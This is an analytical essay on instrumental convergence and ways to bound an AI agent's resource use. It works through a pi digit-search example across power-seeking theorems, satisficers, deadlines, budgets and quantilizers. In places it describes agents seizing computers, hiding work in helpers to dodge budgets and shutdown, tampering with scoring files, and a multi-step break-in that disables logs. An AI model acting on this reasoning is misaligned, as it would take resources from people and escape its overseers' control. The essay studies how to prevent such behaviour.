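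"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" proves three theorems about when an agent will take resources from a region. The first says that if the agent doesn't care about the region's state, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with a best plan, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region. The second says that if the agent can also achieve a better result with those resources than without them, every best plan takes some. The third extends this to regions the agent does care about, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

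One example is a universe made of cells marked 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into an X and releases a unit of energy. It can use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. If there is a region the agent doesn't value, and the other regions start with enough 0s, every best plan burns all the cells in that region, or all but one.

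Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the greater supply of energy in space would not be enough reason for a powerful agent to leave people on Earth alone. Sunlight brings each square metre of land about 10 million joules a day, and the agent would have a reason to take that energy too unless doing so used more resources than it gained.

This model is an imperfect fit for a search because the agent compares the final states of all its plans, so it must already know where each plan leads. Such an agent would know where the first run of 12 sevens begins, and could write down 368,299,898,266 and halt without acquiring more computers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their assumptions make the agent more or less omniscient. They suggest that a model of limited agents could reveal further common means, such as computing power and knowledge of mathematical facts that are hard to compute,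 both of which a searching agent lacks. Their second theorem has a simple counterpart for a searching agent. If more resources raise its chance of success and acquiring them has no downside, every best plan includes acquiring them.

### Power when the goal is unknown

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes fewer assumptions about the world. An agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three possible outcomes. It maximises expected utility under a utility function drawn at random. The draw favours no outcome over another, can produce values anywhere in the allowed range, and has zero probability of making all outcomes equally good.

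At each point in the tree, the agent can bring about a set of "lotteries" (probability distributions over the outcomes). Tarsney treats power as having a larger set. If one position offers every lottery another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to having this effect, though only with considerable idealisation.

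Many positions can't be ranked in this way. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any outcome it likes and face equal chances of the other nine. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the others. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the first position, because it can avoid the bad outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance of that outcome instead of 1/9. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions can predict the choices of random agents in all such cases.

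This doesn't limit predictions about the digit search, because its goal is known. The agent values only a correct report, so it ranks every position by its chance of making one from there. More steps improve its position as long as it can leave the extra computers idle.

Gallow also considers agents with random desires but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. In a single choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one brings more resources. Gallow does find slight biases towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's desires, and towards acts that lead to more choices later. In an earlier draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow illustrates the bias towards more choices with a game. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. Only one plan takes the prize on the first day and all the others wait, so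 an agent that picks a plan and sticks to it will probably wait. But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources.

Gallow and Tarsney differ mainly in what they let the agent care about. Tarsney's agent values only the outcome, which it can reach by different routes. Gallow's agent may also care about the route, so "a correct report after seizing a data centre" and "a correct report without seizing one" can have unrelated values. For example, an agent that most wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to take time off to turn people into computers. This is reasonable for an agent that values the activity of calculating, but an agent rewarded only for the final report would take time off whenever that improved its chance of success.

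Random desires are also a poor guide to the goals people are likely to give a machine. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an online article, instead considers which strategies would serve most goals that have a short description, such as making paperclips or keeping a button pressed. "Report where 12 sevens begin" is such a goal. By contrast, a typical utility function in Gallow's model gives an unrelated value to every possible world, so writing it down would take an enormous list. Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that desires are random, but notes that a machine trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task.

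Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational agent would protect its goal. Gallow finds a slight bias towards preserving goals, which supports Bostrom, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. For a maximiser that judges every plan by its present goal, losing that goal ends the search, just as a power cut would.

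### What the theorems leave out

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) mainly objects that the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares proves too little. Agents that care nothing for a region will strip it, just as Thorstad grinds coffee beans without a thought for their welfare, but this is little evidence about agents that do care. The model also takes the value of each region as an input, and Thorstad asks why designers wouldn't give the human region a high value.

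Thorstad makes a different objection to a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In one of their examples, an agent can enter either of two rooms, each with several states to move between, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. They count the ways of assigning the same set of rewards to different states, and most make one of the rooms better than shutdown because the rooms contain more states. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents with long horizons would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

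Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most agents will go there. So either there is an easy way to make agents harmless, or counting states is a bad way to predict what agents will do. The second is more plausible, and it weakens the case for expecting an agent with an unknown goal to avoid shutdown. The objection doesn't apply to the digit search, because an agent that wants to report a run of sevens gains nothing by entering Dreamland, however many states it contains.

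Gallow's best-known counterexample concerns an agent with a definite goal, to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would only delay the milk, so the agent does neither. The argument works because the errand is short. If a search takes *T* days on one computer, and getting nine more takes *A* days during which the search has to wait, the extra computers save time only if

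*A* + *T*/10 < *T*,

or *A* is less than 0.9*T*. At Yee and Kondo's pace, computing the 1.1 trillion digits an agent should expect to need for 12 sevens takes about nine days. Computers that arrive after a month are no use. For 130 sevens, the expected time is about 10¹¹⁶ years, and an agent in a hurry should spend almost any available time on acquiring computers first.

Even the milk agent may want more resources after it has delivered the milk. If it is slightly unsure whether it went to the right house, and late milk is better than none, checking still has some value. Asking it to deliver quickly discourages it from hoarding resources before the delivery but not afterwards.

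### Resistance and other aims

Taking resources is risky because their owners may fight back. A single-minded agent cares about this risk only if it lowers the chance of success. Suppose the agent must decide at the start whether to try to double its resources, and that failure would end the search. With *p* = 0.5, *h* = 0.01 and 1,000 steps already available, the agent should not accept a risk of failure above about 1 in 23,000, because doubling its resources would barely raise its chance of success.

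With 130 sevens as the target, the agent should accept a risk of up to 50% to double its resources, since that would double its chance of success. To get ten times as many computers, it should accept a risk of up to 90%. Its chance of success is so small that it has little to lose. If it can use up its own steps before trying to get more, it has nothing to lose, and any chance of getting more is worth taking. The threat of resistance therefore restrains an agent that is likely to succeed anyway much more than one whose search is nearly hopeless.

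Human resistance can discourage over-verification when it puts the agent's reward at risk. Another check may be worth only 10⁻¹² of the reward, so if a fight over resources had even a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the 32 paperclips, the agent would do better to leave people alone. A recurring goal, such as a million paperclips every year, gives it more to lose, because resistance now could prevent production in all later years. But if the agent earns its reward for having once made a correct report, people can't take that success away by switching it off, only stop it from checking further.

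An agent with several aims has another reason to limit its search, because time spent on one aim is not available for the others. Suppose each step of the search with *p* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.01 uses computing time that would otherwise bring in a hundred-thousandth of *R*. The agent should then give up after 688 failures. This limits the share of its resources that goes into the search, but not the total it wants, because an agent that wants to find sevens, prove theorems and make paperclips can use more computers for all three.

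A second aim limits acquisition only if acquisition damages that aim. Thorstad would have many uses for the money from a bank robbery but also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power may not destroy all its rival countries, because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

Thorstad thinks advanced AI systems are likely to have such concerns. When Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, the model refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research. This shows that the model could recognise a competing moral reason. It is weaker evidence of how an agent would act over a long task, and an agent that really had only one aim would have no competing reason to weigh.

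The third theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggests that, to restrain the agent, a second aim must be worth more to it than the extra resources would add to the search. In the example with *p* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.01, going from 100 to 200 steps adds 0.116*R*, so the agent would have to value whatever it had to damage at more than that. For 130 sevens, even all the computing that Lloyd estimated for the history of the universe would give only about a one in 11 billion chance of success. An agent that valued leaving the Earth intact at a billionth of *R* would therefore leave it alone, although the same agent without that concern would risk almost anything for more computers.

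## Goal wordings that limit spending

A designer who doesn't want to rely on resistance, or on the agent caring about something else, can try to write a limit into the goal. There are at least seven ways to do this. Some fail if the target is absent, and some limit something other than spending. Unless stated otherwise, the examples use *p* = 0.5, *h* = 0.01 and *R* = 1,000, as before.

### Capped utility

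An agent that earns *R* for every run of 12 sevens in pi always has a reason to compute more digits, because pi probably contains infinitely many such runs. Rewarding only the first run limits the agent's total reward but not its resource use, because each extra step still raises its chance of finding one. If no such run exists, the agent never stops searching.

Capping the reward at one find prevents some extreme gambles. An agent rewarded for every find would give up a certain find for a one-in-a-million chance of ten million finds. With the cap, it would keep the certain find, because extra finds would add nothing to its reward.

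A cap on utility may not limit effort, even when success is easy. *Task goal*, an online article on bounded goals, uses the example of the broomstick that Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron in Disney's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". In the example, the broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full by 1 pm and 0 otherwise. The broomstick can't be certain that the cauldron is full, since its cameras or memory might be faulty. Another bucket always makes success slightly more likely, so it keeps pouring and floods the workshop. The article uses the word "task" only for a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible in a bounded space, in limited time and with limited effort. The broomstick's goal involves only one cauldron and one deadline, but it isn't a task in this sense because there is no limit to the effort that would serve it.

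### A probability threshold

A designer could instead tell the agent only to make success probable enough. An agent that accepts any plan that reaches a set level, instead of looking for the best plan, is called a satisficer. The term comes from Herbert Simon, who studied how people make decisions with limited time and knowledge.

Let *t* be the probability of success that the agent must reach. A search of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*(1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ), so the agent needs

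*n* = ln(1 − *t*/*p*) / ln(1 − *h*)

steps, rounded up.

| Required probability, *t* | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 69 |
| 0.4 | 161 |
| 0.49 | 390 |
| 0.499 | 619 |
| 0.5 or more | No number is enough |

Once *t* reaches *p*, even an endless search can't meet the threshold, because it can only find a target that exists. A threshold below *p* can also be impractical to meet. For 12 sevens, where *p* is close to 1, a 95% chance of success requires searching about 3.3 trillion positions, which would take 26 days at Yee and Kondo's pace. The same chance for 130 sevens requires searching about 3.3 × 10¹³⁰ positions.

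The agent must also apply the threshold only once, before it starts. Suppose it instead looks for a new plan after every failure, one with a 0.4 chance of success from that point on. Each failure lowers its belief that the target exists, so the plan it needs gets longer. At the start it needs 161 steps, and after 40 failures it needs about 615 more. After 41 failures, the probability that the target exists is below 0.4, so no plan can meet the threshold.

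Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, distinguishes optimisers who account for the resources a search uses, and so limit how much they put into it, from satisficers, who limit how good a result they insist on finding. If nothing good enough turns up, the satisficer's rule gives no reason to stop. Schmidtz adds that a satisficer may have immoderate standards, like a person whose goal in life is to be a millionaire by the age of thirty. People looking for a house avoid an endless search by combining rules. They might take the first satisfactory house, or the best so far if a month passes without a satisfactory one, and they lower their standards after enough disappointments.

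The designer needs to specify what a satisficer should do when no plan reaches its target level. Otherwise, one natural default is to choose the plan that comes closest, which makes the satisficer act exactly like a maximiser.

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, tested a satisficing program with a required level of average reward that it could not reach. The program repeatedly chooses among eight options, each of which gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability unknown to the program, and otherwise gives 0. It picks the option with the highest score, which is the option's average reward minus the required level, multiplied by the option's share of past choices. When some option is above the level, the program tends to pick options it has tried often, so its choices settle. When every option falls short, all the scores are negative and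 the program tends to pick options it has rarely tried.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, proved that the program eventually settles on a good enough option, but their proof assumes that one exists. Shinriki and colleagues set the level for "good enough" at 1, the highest possible payout, and averaged the results of 1,000 simulations. The program never settled, and its losses compared with always choosing the best option grew in proportion to the number of choices it made.

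For example, if two options give average rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, they fall short of the level by 0.2 and 0.8. The program keeps their scores roughly equal, so it chooses the better option about four times as often and continues to choose the worse one about a fifth of the time forever.

A version of the program that lowered its satisfaction level in response to the results lost less. The researchers also tested SAT-UCB+, another satisficing method, which switches to a standard optimising rule whenever no option seems good enough. The experiment shows that a satisficer with an unreachable level can go on exploring indefinitely. It is not an example of runaway resource use, because none of these programs could stop choosing or acquire anything.

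Lowering the required chance of success would not necessarily end the digit search. Suppose the agent always requires a chance equal to 80% of its current belief that the target exists. After any number of failed steps, it would still need another 161, so it would never stop.

### Whether a satisficer becomes a maximiser

An agent with *t* = 0.4 has no reason to take more than 161 steps, but also no reason not to. *Task goal* makes the same point about the broomstick. Flooding the whole workshop would satisfy a rule to fill the cauldron with at least 95% probability, even though the rule seems bounded.

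Armstrong (2011) went further in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, concluding that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers unless very well-designed rules prevent them from becoming maximisers. A maximiser does at least as well on average as a satisficer with the same utility function. So if a satisficer has a plan that reaches its target level of utility, it could also turn itself into a maximiser and carry out the plan as one. For a program that can rewrite itself, this may be easier than carrying out a complicated plan as a satisficer.

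The general argument shows only that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to a satisficer, so the word "want" in the title is too strong. Taking 161 steps is also acceptable, as is seizing every computer on Earth and taking a trillion steps. The agent's choice depends on details the threshold doesn't cover, such as which acceptable plan it thinks of first. A designer who wants the plan that uses the fewest resources has to specify that in the goal, which requires deciding what counts as a resource.

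In some cases, though, becoming a maximiser is the only way to reach the level. A commenter called BruceyB gave the example of Sally, a satisficer who needs an expected nine paperclips and appears on a game show. The show starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. As a satisficer, Sally would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect

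½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 paperclips,

which is too few. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten and could expect exactly nine, so she rewrites herself.

One reply was that Sally could choose a whole plan at the start instead of judging each move separately. The plan "if offered nine, refuse" reaches her level, and she can follow it without rewriting herself. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximiser, but this is true only when only one plan is good enough. If several are, a satisficer can choose among them by another rule, such as taking the one that uses the fewest resources.

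Another commenter proposed putting the level inside the utility function, so that nine paperclips and ten are equally good. Sally then expects 8.5 whatever she does and has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that this agent is a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and they agreed that their dispute was about words. But this agent and a satisficer would behave differently. A satisficer that needs an average of nine paperclips would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the average is ten. The agent with capped utility would reject that gamble but would have a reason to keep counting its paperclips.

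*Not all non maximisers become maximisers* describes a satisficer with an upper limit as well as a lower one. It must keep its expected utility between the two limits, and becoming a maximiser could push it above the upper one. In the digit search, requiring a chance of success between 0.40 and 0.41 would allow from 161 to 170 steps. But the upper limit on success does not limit resources, because an agent could also search with every computer it can get, which brings its chance close to 0.5, and then randomly withhold 19% of its finds. The article presents the design as a curiosity with no direct use.

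### A cost for every resource

If the goal subtracts a penalty *c* for each step, an agent with *p* below 1 stops after a finite number of steps, at most 219 when *c* = 1. The penalty also limits excessive verification.

This works only if the goal charges the agent for everything it uses. Setting a charge too low does moderate damage, but leaving out a whole category of resource use does much more. Suppose the agent can start a helper program for a one-time charge of 1, and the goal doesn't charge for the helper's steps. The agent's expected profit is about 291 if it searches by itself, and about 499 if it starts a helper that takes 1,000 steps. It will therefore delegate the search, and its goal gives it no reason to stop the helper.

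*Design Principles for Safe AGI* (Omohundro, 2011) lists properties that designers should prove about a program. One is that the program and any computation it starts use only specified resources. The goal must also cover different kinds of resources. If it penalizes only processor time, the agent can save processor time by using more electricity, memory or human labor.

Capping the total penalty is another mistake. Designers sometimes prefer bounded utilities, and might cap the total penalty at 100. The agent would then be penalized for its first 100 steps but not for any later ones. An endless search would have an expected utility of at least 400, more than the agent could expect from stopping at any point.

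### A deadline

A deadline limits how long an agent searches, but it can give the agent a reason to acquire more computers. A patient agent that nothing can interrupt has no use for a second computer. If a deadline leaves it time for only 100 steps, its chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.317. Ten computers working in parallel would raise that chance to almost 0.5, so the agent would benefit from acquiring nine more.

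The agent could also use part of its time to acquire more computers. Suppose it can double its computers every week, but cannot search while doing so. To get as many search steps as possible before the deadline, it should keep doubling until 1.44 weeks before the end and then search. With a year available, it would by then have about 10¹⁵ times as many computers as it started with. Real growth would run into obstacles long before that, but a distant deadline is still a weak limit for an agent looking for 130 sevens, because it could use all those computers.

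One proposal is to limit both scale and time, as in "make a million paperclips today" or "deliver a quart of milk in the next ten minutes". After the deadline, the agent has either succeeded or failed and can no longer correct an error, so it has no reason to keep working or checking. If only the scale were limited, the agent could still correct errors, so it would still have a reason to keep checking.

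The two limits don't restrain the agent before the deadline. It can use any resources within reach to search and check, so other people are protected only by how little it can seize in that time. Ten minutes may be short enough for most agents, though a very capable one could still take over many computers connected to the internet. Ten years would be far too long. The goal must also be worded to concern what is true at the deadline. If the reward depends on what a judge believes a week later, the agent has another week to influence the judge.

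A deadline also raises the question of whether the agent should care about what happens afterward. Tyler's *Stopping Superintelligence* describes this as a dilemma. A machine that cares about the world after its switch-off date has a reason to leave helpers behind to manage that world, while one that doesn't care can push its problems past the date. For example, a machine that values nothing after 2100 won't protect the later environment from its waste. Similarly, an agent looking for sevens by Friday would have no reason to avoid ruining its computers on Saturday.

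### Discounting

An impatient agent values a reward less the later it arrives. With *c* = 0, such an agent still never gives up a long search, because the discounted value of the next step is always greater than zero.

Discounting the future does not necessarily stop an agent from expanding, even when expansion uses up resources. Bostrom considered an agent that discounts the future exponentially and expands through space. Because nothing can travel faster than light, its resources can grow only at a polynomial rate, which is slower than the rate at which their present value shrinks. Resources it would gain in 100 million years are therefore worth almost nothing to it today. But the same discount applies to the resources it would spend launching a probe at that time, so when the time comes, launching another probe will be as worthwhile as before.

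Discounting also makes early acquisition more attractive. An agent that discounts its reward by a share *d* per step values a search the same as a patient agent that faces a chance *d* of interruption after each step. Extra computers speed up the search, which reduces the first agent's loss from discounting and the second agent's risk of being interrupted before it finds the target. The next table compares one computer with ten and gives the longest time the agent should be willing to suspend its search to acquire the other nine.

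| Discount per step | Value with one computer | Value with ten | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | No delay gains anything |
| 0.1% | 455 | 495 | 84 steps |
| 1% | 251 | 457 | 59 steps |
| 50% | 10 | 87 | 3 steps |

A very impatient agent won't wait long for more computers, so impatience discourages slow projects such as building factories. Bostrom likewise notes that a very high discount rate can discourage investment in technology. But impatience also encourages taking whatever is already nearby, because a very impatient agent has the most to gain from computers it can seize immediately. They would make its search almost nine times as valuable.

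### Success either way

All these wordings reward the agent only if it finds a run. A designer can instead ask the agent to search the first *N* decimals for a run of *k* sevens and report what it found. With *k* = 12 and *N* = 1 trillion, the correct report is that there is one at decimal 368,299,898,266. With *N* = 300 billion, the correct report is that there is none. Both reports earn *R*, so the agent can succeed whatever the digits of pi turn out to be.

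This wording removes the demand for resources that comes from the target's absence. With an open-ended goal, the agent's expected reward is less than *R* mainly because the target may be absent or too far away, and the agent can only respond by taking more steps. With the new goal, the target's absence does not reduce the expected reward, which is *R* multiplied by the probability that the agent finishes the search and reports correctly. Testing position *N* + 1 does not increase that probability.

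*The advantage of not being open-ended*, an article on setting tasks for computers, argues that a task should have a finite budget and that the computer should always be able to determine whether its solution meets the criteria for completion. A search for 130 sevens in pi meets these conditions only if it is limited, for example to the first trillion decimals.

The designer still has to choose *N*, and a longer search always has a better chance of finding the run. Schmidtz discusses a similar problem from the philosopher John Pollock. An immortal owns a bottle of "EverBetter Wine", which improves so quickly that waiting one more day is always worthwhile. No day is the best one to drink it, but never drinking it is the worst choice, so a sensible immortal picks a date such as New Year's Eve and keeps to it. A designer can choose *N* in the same way, but it must be small enough for the agent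 to finish the search. If the first search finds nothing, a person can decide whether to order another, instead of leaving that decision to an agent that always gains by continuing.

The goal should also reward the search itself and not just a correct answer. Otherwise, an agent asked whether 130 sevens occur in a row in the first trillion decimals of pi could answer "no" without looking and almost certainly be right. The goal could ask for results that only a real search would produce, such as the number of sevens in each block of a billion decimals. The reward should also be the same whether or not the agent reports finding the sevens. If reporting a find earned more, the agent could gain by tampering with the file of digits or with the program that scores its report.

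Counting either result as a success does not limit how much the agent checks its answer, and a negative report may lead to even more checking. The agent can confirm a run at a particular place by recomputing the digits there, but to confirm that a trillion decimals contain no run, it has to go through all of them again, and a single missed run would make its report false. If steps carry no penalty, a maximiser would repeat the whole search indefinitely.

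The goal can therefore also specify the checks. It can tell the agent to search the first *N* decimals, repeat the calculation once with a different formula, and report the result or any disagreement. Reporting a disagreement then satisfies the goal, so the agent doesn't have to resolve it. The agent also no longer gains by making its answer more certain than two calculations can make it. However, its records of having done both calculations could be wrong, and a maximiser with no penalty for extra steps would check them. To prevent this, the goal needs a penalty or limit on resource use that includes checking.

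### A fixed budget

The most direct wording limits the agent to *B* steps and gives no reward if it uses more. Unlike a penalty for using steps, this limit doesn't depend on *p*, *h* or *R*, and it applies whether or not the target exists. The agent may still use all *B* steps when fewer would do, because steps within the limit don't reduce its reward.

*The advantage of not being open-ended* gives the example of a program that must improve a chess program and may also improve itself. It first receives 10,000 processor cycles to write a proposal for dividing a further 10,000,000 between the two jobs, then waits for a person to approve it. The budget turns the open question of how much self-improvement is worthwhile into a simple division of cycles that a less capable program could check. According to the article, the program might still get around the budget by having another computer do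 part of the work and treating the answer as data.

Tyler sees this as a question of what counts as part of the agent. Humans have an intuitive sense of where they end, but a machine can build other machines or hire people. If someone switches it off, its many helpers might continue the original task. A machine that expects people to switch it off has a reason to spread its work among helpers beforehand.

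Tyler proposes making the machine count the helpers it builds as parts of its own body, so that switching itself off includes switching them off. It should also keep track of outside contractors and tell them to stop. Before anyone switches it off, it should enter a "quiescent state", in which its utility depends on not doing the things that earned it utility before. If any helper is still searching, the machine then has a reason to stop it. Tyler considers the problem reasonably tractable, but also recommends shutting the machine down frequently for inspection.

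These rules can create a new open-ended goal. An agent that loses its reward if any helper ever resumes the search has a reason to watch its former helpers forever, or to make sure they can never work again. Similarly, Tyler notes that a machine told to take no action after a certain date might destroy itself to make sure it stays off, in an extreme case with a nuclear bomb. The budget should therefore cover monitoring too, and the agent's responsibility for its helpers should end once it has taken reasonable precautions.

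The agent's understanding of the budget may also differ from the designer's. Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, points out that a system interprets a limit in its utility function through its own model of the world. It might not count a calculation run on a graphics chip as a "step", for example. Omohundro therefore recommends that designers also use their own model of the machine to prove that it will stay within its limits. The proof can fail where that model is wrong, and a system that gains by breaking its limits will look for such situations. Omohundro concludes that designers need both this proof and a utility function that gives the system no reason to break its limits.

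A commenter on *The advantage of not being open-ended* argued that limiting an AI's resources is not enough if its goal could still benefit from more. The AI would then search for a way around the limit, and its makers would be hoping the search fails. The better approach is to choose a goal that needs only limited resources.

In the search for 130 sevens, an agent with a budget of 10¹⁵ steps has about a 10⁻¹¹⁵ chance of a find, so a loophole that doubled its steps without counting as overspending would double its expected reward. If the goal is instead to search the first trillion decimals and report the result either way, 10¹⁵ steps are more than enough for the search and several full checks, so the same loophole would add almost nothing to its expected reward.

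### The wordings compared

The table is based on *p* = 0.5, *h* = 0.01, *R* = 1,000 and the assumption that steps carry no penalty unless the goal wording includes one.

| Wording | Limit on the search | Does it hold if the target is absent? | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped utility: pay for one find only | None before a find | No | Another step or check always helps slightly |
| Probability threshold *t* | 161 steps are enough for *t* = 0.4 | Only if *t* is below *p* and the agent fixes its plan at the start | Wasteful plans also pass, and an unreachable level can produce a maximiser |
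| Cost *c* per step | 219 steps for *c* = 1 | Yes, if *p* is below 1 | The agent shifts work to helpers or resources that the goal doesn't charge for |
| Deadline | Time only | Yes, for time | The agent seizes more computers before the deadline |
| Discounting | None | No | Impatience makes early acquisition more valuable |
| Success either way | The first *N* positions | Yes | *N* is too large, or checking has no limit |
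| Fixed budget *B* | *B* steps | Yes | The agent's count leaves out some of what it uses |

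## Agent designs that limit how hard it tries

A designer can also leave the goal open-ended and change how the agent chooses its actions. In the designs below, the agent still looks for a run of *k* sevens and steps carry no penalty. The examples again use *p* = 0.5, *h* = 0.01 and *R* = 1,000, unless stated otherwise.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer picks at random from the better actions in an ordinary range, instead of searching for the best possible action. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the design, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The agent needs a trusted distribution *D*, which gives each action a probability, such as how likely a human programmer would be to take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the top actions whose probabilities add up to a chosen fraction *q*. (This *q* is unrelated to the limit on false discoveries.) It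 then draws one at random, in proportion to their probabilities in *D*.

Suppose that half of all programmers would test 10 positions of pi and stop, 40% would test 100, and nearly all the rest would test 1,000. One in a million would seize other people's computers and test a million positions. A quantilizer that uses these programmers as its trusted distribution would behave as follows:

| Fraction, *q* | Chance of finding the target | Chance of seizing computers |
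|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.201 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.354 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.49998 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.49998 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | Almost exactly 0.5 | Certain |

With *q* = 1, the agent imitates the programmers. With *q* = 0.1, it nearly always tests up to 1,000 positions and then gives up, even though extra steps carry no penalty, because the programmers it imitates do. Lowering *q* to 0.01 makes the agent ten times as likely to seize computers and hardly improves the search.

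The guarantee follows from the way the agent draws its action. The probabilities of the actions it keeps add up to *q* and have to add up to 1, so the agent divides each of them by *q*. All other actions get a probability of zero. No action can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in *D*. If *Q*(*a*) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action *a*, and *harm*(*a*) is the damage that action does, which is never negative, then

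Σ *Q*(*a*) × *harm*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*) × *harm*(*a*).

The expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution, even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful. In the example, a one-in-a-million chance of seizing computers becomes one in 10,000 at *q* = 0.01, the largest increase possible, because seizing computers ranks first. The same limit applies to good ideas. If one programmer in a million would think of a much faster algorithm, this agent would use it at most once in 10,000 searches.

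### When every plan scores alike

If someone proves that the run doesn't exist, every plan has an expected utility of zero, so all plans tie in the ranking. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines a quantilizer that settles ties in proportion to the original probabilities. This agent would act like an ordinary programmer and seize computers one time in a million. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) allows any order among tied actions, so seizing computers could come first by chance. The agent would then do it one time in 10,000, for no benefit.

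A nearly hopeless search is a harder case, because there is no exact tie. With 130 sevens as the target, testing a million positions instead of 1,000 raises the chance of success by about 10⁻¹²⁴. The quantilizer ranks plans by utility but ignores how much they differ, so it accepts a hundredfold increase in the risk of seizing computers for this tiny gain. Carey's post *When to use quantilization* recommends imitating the trusted distribution when all plans have the same utility, since departing from it adds risk without benefit. The same advice makes sense here, but the designer would have to add a check for plans that are almost equally good.

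### Repeated choices and hidden harm

The guarantee covers a single draw. If the agent makes 10,000 separate choices, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of seizing computers, it has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once. A programmer facing the same 10,000 choices has about a 1% chance.

Harm that requires several steps is a bigger problem. Suppose a break-in takes three unusual steps: guessing a password, switching off a log and copying a program to another machine. If programmers take each step 1% of the time, independently of the others, they take all three once in a million times. An agent that draws a whole plan with *q* = 0.01 would take all three at most once in 10,000 times. But an agent that makes a new draw at each step could take all three every time, because the unusual action can make up the whole top 1% at each step. With *m* draws, the limit on how many times likelier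 the agent is than the programmers to take all the steps rises from 1/*q* to 1/*q*ᵐ.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the design to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for them. It generalises the case of repeated games in which each choice does separate harm. The break-in doesn't meet that condition, because its three steps do damage only in combination.

Another condition is that actions can't have large hidden benefits. Suppose half of the programmers' actions each do 1,000 units of hidden good and the other half each 1,000 units of hidden harm. The programmers do no harm on average, but a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half. Carey proved that if hidden effects can be unlimited in both directions, only exact imitation guarantees a minimum level of performance.

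Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of human play and a flawed score. In one task, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although the real aim was to stay up and move forward. In all three tasks, programs that learned to maximise the flawed score did badly by the real measure, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee.

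### Where a trusted distribution could come from

Nobody can write down how likely a sensible person is to take each possible action, so *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a language model on human text, asking it how a good person would do the task, drawing many answers and keeping the best. With 100 draws, the chance of choosing any particular plan is at most 100 times its chance in a single draw, the same limit as for *q* = 0.01. This takes about 100 times as much computing as one draw, which is a real drawback for a design meant to save resources.

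The article expresses doubt that the method is worth using. The model might imitate someone who only thinks they are good, and drawing more answers raises the chance of getting one that no human would write. One commenter replied that quantilizers should be compared with ordinary maximisers, which may be much more dangerous, and that the main risk is a training distribution that wasn't safe to begin with.

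A list that gives every possible plan the same probability would be easy to write but offer little protection. There are far more ways to use 1,000 seized computers than to use one, so most of the plans could involve seizing computers. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a design that someone could build.

### Aspiration-based agents

A satisficer accepts any plan that reaches its threshold, including the most extreme one. Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have worked on agents that instead try to make an expected value exactly equal to a target, which they call an aspiration.

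The agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected values it can reach from each situation. It then picks an action that keeps the target within reach. If no single action does, it picks one that falls short and one that overshoots, and chooses between them at random with probabilities that make the average equal the target. After seeing what happens, it resets the target to the same relative position between the lowest and highest values reachable from the new situation. If the agent predicts the effects of its actions correctly and the first target is reachable, the overall expected value equals that target.

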